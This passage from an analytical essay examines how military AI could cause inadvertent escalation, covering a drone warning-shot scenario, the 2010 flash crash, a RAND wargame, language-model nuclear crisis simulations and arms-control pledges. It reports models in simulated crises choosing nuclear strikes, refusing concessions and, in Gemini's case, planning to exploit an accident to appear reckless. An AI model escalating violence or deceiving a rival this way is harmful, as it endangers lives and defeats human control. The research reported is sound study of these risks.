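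Nobody may ever be able to find out whether some strikes relied on machine learning. When Airwars asked about a man's death in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson replied that the armed forces cannot tell which specific strikes used it.

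## Accidents, escalation and ways to keep control

The strike on the school in Minab resulted from one side's software and decisions, whereas Virilio's integral accident would spread through systems that react to one another. The closest equivalent in war to such an accident is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended or foresaw. States got into conflicts this way long before computers, but machines could act too quickly for anyone to notice the misunderstanding.

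### How two automated forces could start a fight

In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which underwater drones get into an unintended fight that leads to war. This happens partly because an autonomous system cannot work out what a warning shot means.

Suppose a drone fires a warning shot at a rival that has come too close. A human captain would understand it as a demand to turn back, but the rival's software may register only that something has fired, and shoot back. The first drone then detects a real attack and calls in nearby aircraft, which set off the other side's defences. Each system has followed its instructions and treated the other's reaction as hostile. By the time the two governments hear about the first shot, several vessels are fighting and the latest reports describe an enemy attack. *How Could AI Eliminate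 Humanity?* (2026) points out that this kind of escalation can happen without an AI deciding to start a war.

When reactions are faster, more of them can happen before a minister hears the news. If the news takes ten minutes to arrive, there can be 300 reactions in that time if each takes two seconds, but only two if an officer spends five minutes approving each one.

But whether the fight grows depends on the rules that designers have written. If each reaction is 10 per cent stronger than the last, the exchange will be about 17 times as violent after a minute, whereas if each is 10 per cent weaker, it will have shrunk to about 4 per cent of its original strength. Speed determines how long people have to notice a bad rule. Such an accident would therefore be a design error of the kind Stratton described, with the added difficulty that neither side's designers know the other side's rules.

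### The flash crash of 2010

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares this danger to the Flash Crash of 2010. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he asked whether fast military systems could produce a "flash war".

American market regulators reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. On an afternoon when traders were nervous, an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the rate of selling at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but together bought only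 about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close.

The selling program made the same kind of mistake as the drones. Its rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, although much of that trading was other machines reselling the contracts it had just sold. Then an automatic safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and within about twenty minutes the market had recovered most of the sudden drop.

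The comparison fails here, as Scharre recognises. An exchange can halt all trading at once, but no authority can pause a war, and a force that stops while its enemy continues may lose its ships. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that day, but nobody can undo a sinking. Falling prices attract bargain hunters, while a weakened enemy may only invite another attack.

In another respect, war is safer than the market, because shares change hands in milliseconds while ships and aircraft need hours to reach a fight and eventually run out of ammunition. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous use of AI in cyberwarfare, which has no such delays. He also thinks a general loss of control would take decades to develop, and in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he calls it unlikely in the near or even medium term. The flash crash is good evidence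 that simple rules can interact badly at high speed, but it doesn't show much about how often armed forces will meet under such rules.

### Did speed cause the escalation in RAND's wargame?

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all of them had many autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

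A move-by-move account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, suggests other causes too. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Nobody had died yet, and the Chinese side may have thought attacking machines carried little risk. But Japan and the United States decided not to tolerate any more attacks and sank a crewed submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

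Speed explains little of this sequence. The blockade confused the Americans because they could not see its purpose, and the decision to sink the submarine was deliberate. The game does show that people may take more risks when the first losses are only machines, which is a danger even in a slow conflict. But a single game cannot show what the same players would have done without autonomous systems.

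RAND also judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, which was roughly how Japan and the United States fought, and much more likely when those roles are reversed, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement let China choose when to escalate. That result supports Lacy's account of the arms race, because a government that keeps people in charge may fear that its rival will take the initiative.

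### Language models in simulated crises

In newer experiments, language models play the leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash command rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a move, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which did not have to match its move.

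At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident. This happened in 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose an extreme but lesser step that an accident turned into all-out war. Such accidents do the most harm when a crisis has already escalated that far.

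The models sometimes tried to take advantage of accidents. After one, Gemini's written reasoning included a plan to secure its territorial gains by exploiting the impression that it was reckless. Hotlines, by contrast, depend on leaders wanting the other side to know when something was a mistake.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline limited the number of turns and did not require the model to think faster, so this result does not prove that haste causes escalation. The deadline made defeat final after a certain turn, which gave the losing side a reason to gamble. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

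A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose an actual attack in less than 2 per cent. Each question required only one decision, whereas Payne's games let a conflict build up over many turns, so the results provide little evidence of how a long exchange between two machines would end.

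Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The language of the question can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models faced the same choice in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Advice this inconsistent would be dangerous in a crisis, whether decisions were made quickly or slowly.

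These experiments measure what models choose, but none varies how quickly the two sides have to respond, so none tests Virilio's claim. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that the models are more aggressive than human leaders would be.

### How AI could give leaders more time

Faster analysis could give leaders back some of the decision time that faster weapons take away. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that software that recognised a missile launch sooner would give a leader longer to think. Virilio put the warning time in 1972 at ten minutes. If staff needed four of those minutes to confirm a launch, the leader would have six left, but if software confirmed it in one minute, the leader would have nine.

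The extra minutes help only if somebody uses them to question the warning. In 1983 a Soviet system warned of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and reported a malfunction. An AI system for the same job would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to study. Operators who trusted it too much might not question its warnings as Petrov did.

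Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. This sequence is plausible for software that people use every day, but it is less reassuring for nuclear warning systems, because officers may never have a real attack to check them against.

AI may help more with warnings that come long before any missile is launched. Scharre points out that American intelligence and satellite images revealed Russia's preparations before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States had time to share this information with its allies. If AI makes it harder to gather an army in secret, governments will face fewer surprise attacks and diplomats will have more time to work.

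But when one side can see more, the other may have less time to decide. A nuclear power relies on being able to retaliate after an attack, known as its second-strike capability, and often hides missiles on submarines or mobile launchers to protect it. If its leaders believe that AI can find those missiles, they may plan to fire as soon as they are warned of an attack, or let local commanders decide to fire. Decision time therefore depends on a state's confidence in its forces as well as on the speed of its machines. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make such forces easy to destroy, because a launcher can move before a weapon arrives and tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors. But leaders may still act on the fear, so he expects more dangerous uses of AI in states that doubt their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, than in the United States.

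### AI in the decision to go to war

Most debate about military AI concerns weapons and targets, but Erskine and Miller, who study international politics and security, look at the earlier decision to start a war. They think AI could affect that decision in two ways. An automatic defence might respond to a cyberattack or an encounter at sea with an act of war, or a decision-support system might supply the predictions and recommendations that leaders rely on.

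Their main worry about escalation is that states may misread each other. A government assumes that people on the rival's side are deliberating, feeling fear and sometimes holding back. If a machine has chosen or strongly shaped the rival's response, that assumption may be wrong. A diplomat might take a pause as an offer to talk when a program has only failed to find a target.

Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", though they also admit the idea is still speculative. Intelligence agencies already use AI, so it affects what leaders know, and companies have reportedly tested systems that predict an enemy's attacks, but neither fact shows that a government will let software recommend a war.

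Erskine and Miller are more persuasive about the limits of keeping a "human in the loop", which means that no action goes ahead without a person's decision. An American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and several might use AI systems that disagree. They fear that this would add to a leader's confusion. Open disagreement could also be useful, because it would show the president that the AI advice was uncertain. A single confident summary that hid this uncertainty would be more dangerous, especially if the model would have given different advice when asked again.

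### Lacy's case for design and Öberg's objection

Lacy's remedy begins long before a crisis. In *(Re)Designing Security and War?*, Lacy (2023) looks at scholars who work with artists, architects and filmmakers on security problems, and at the military design movement. He argues that critical and military designers have different aims but both believe in openness and collaboration. Both think that, at a time of "technological acceleration", traditional institutions cannot make sense of an uncertain future on their own.

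In *Warfare as design* (2018), the Swedish scholar Dan Öberg warned that armies can use creativity to wage war more freely. He argued that military design keeps the simplified concepts of ordinary planning and adds an ideal of the officer as an artist who breaks rules, so that creativity becomes an aim of war in itself. His examples include Israeli operations in Nablus, where soldiers used the inventive tactic of avoiding the streets by blasting through the walls of homes. They locked the families in one room, sometimes for days and often without water or food.

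Rejecting creativity would not make war more humane, since Öberg's history also shows the harm that unimaginative planning can do. In Vietnam, American planners measured progress by counting bodies, and units earned points and promotions according to how many people they killed. Commanders who judge an AI system by how many targets it produces risk repeating that error.

Lacy accepts the danger and says the designers he studies worry about it too. He wants scholars to stay alert to it while studying more widely how different groups use creative methods. This is a good reason to study military design, but it does not explain what would stop an army from using the methods to plan another operation like the one in Nablus. Openness can prevent this only if outsiders can refuse to take part, publish their criticism or help decide what the army may do.

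Armies may also ignore the designers. *A military design movement*, a study of these experiments, describes institutional resistance and cases where the military destroyed radical ideas to protect its established beliefs. This weakens the case for both Öberg's fear and Lacy's hope.

The most practical way to use design against the speed of automated warfare is to imagine accidents before they happen. Deeks's warning shot and RAND's baffling blockade are both useful fictional scenarios because designers can learn from them which rules to change. But this work helps only during the years of development and testing, not once two automated forces are exchanging fire.

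### Pledges, pauses and hotlines

Governments have agreed most readily on human control of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, by August 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had said in some form that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi made such a commitment together in November 2024.

These pledges matter, but they mostly cover a decision few leaders wanted to hand over anyway. Russia's case shows how hard it is to know what such a pledge means in practice. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that by most accounts would pass authority to launch to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. A person would still take part, but the decision would no longer belong to a head of state. Experts disagree about whether Perimeter ever became fully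 operational.

Rules for other military AI are weaker. In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul, which warns of miscalculation and escalation. Erskine and Miller note that governments have concentrated on weapons and rarely discussed AI that advises leaders on whether to fight. None of the commitments they describe limits how fast an automatic system may respond in a conventional battle or a cyberattack, where a flash war would most likely begin.

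Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but does not know how to put one into practice. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. States would share information about the systems they deploy and about accidents. He thinks it would work best in peacetime. As of 2026, it remains a proposal.

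A hotline would help leaders explain an accident, as it did after the attack on the *Liberty* in 1967, but somebody has to stop the shooting long enough to make the call. A state could build that pause into its own forces without waiting for a treaty. For example, a patrol drone might fire once in self-defence, then withdraw and signal for orders. A navy would not accept this rule for a ship under missile attack, and an enemy who knew about it could exploit it. But on a peacetime patrol, the worst likely result is losing the drone.
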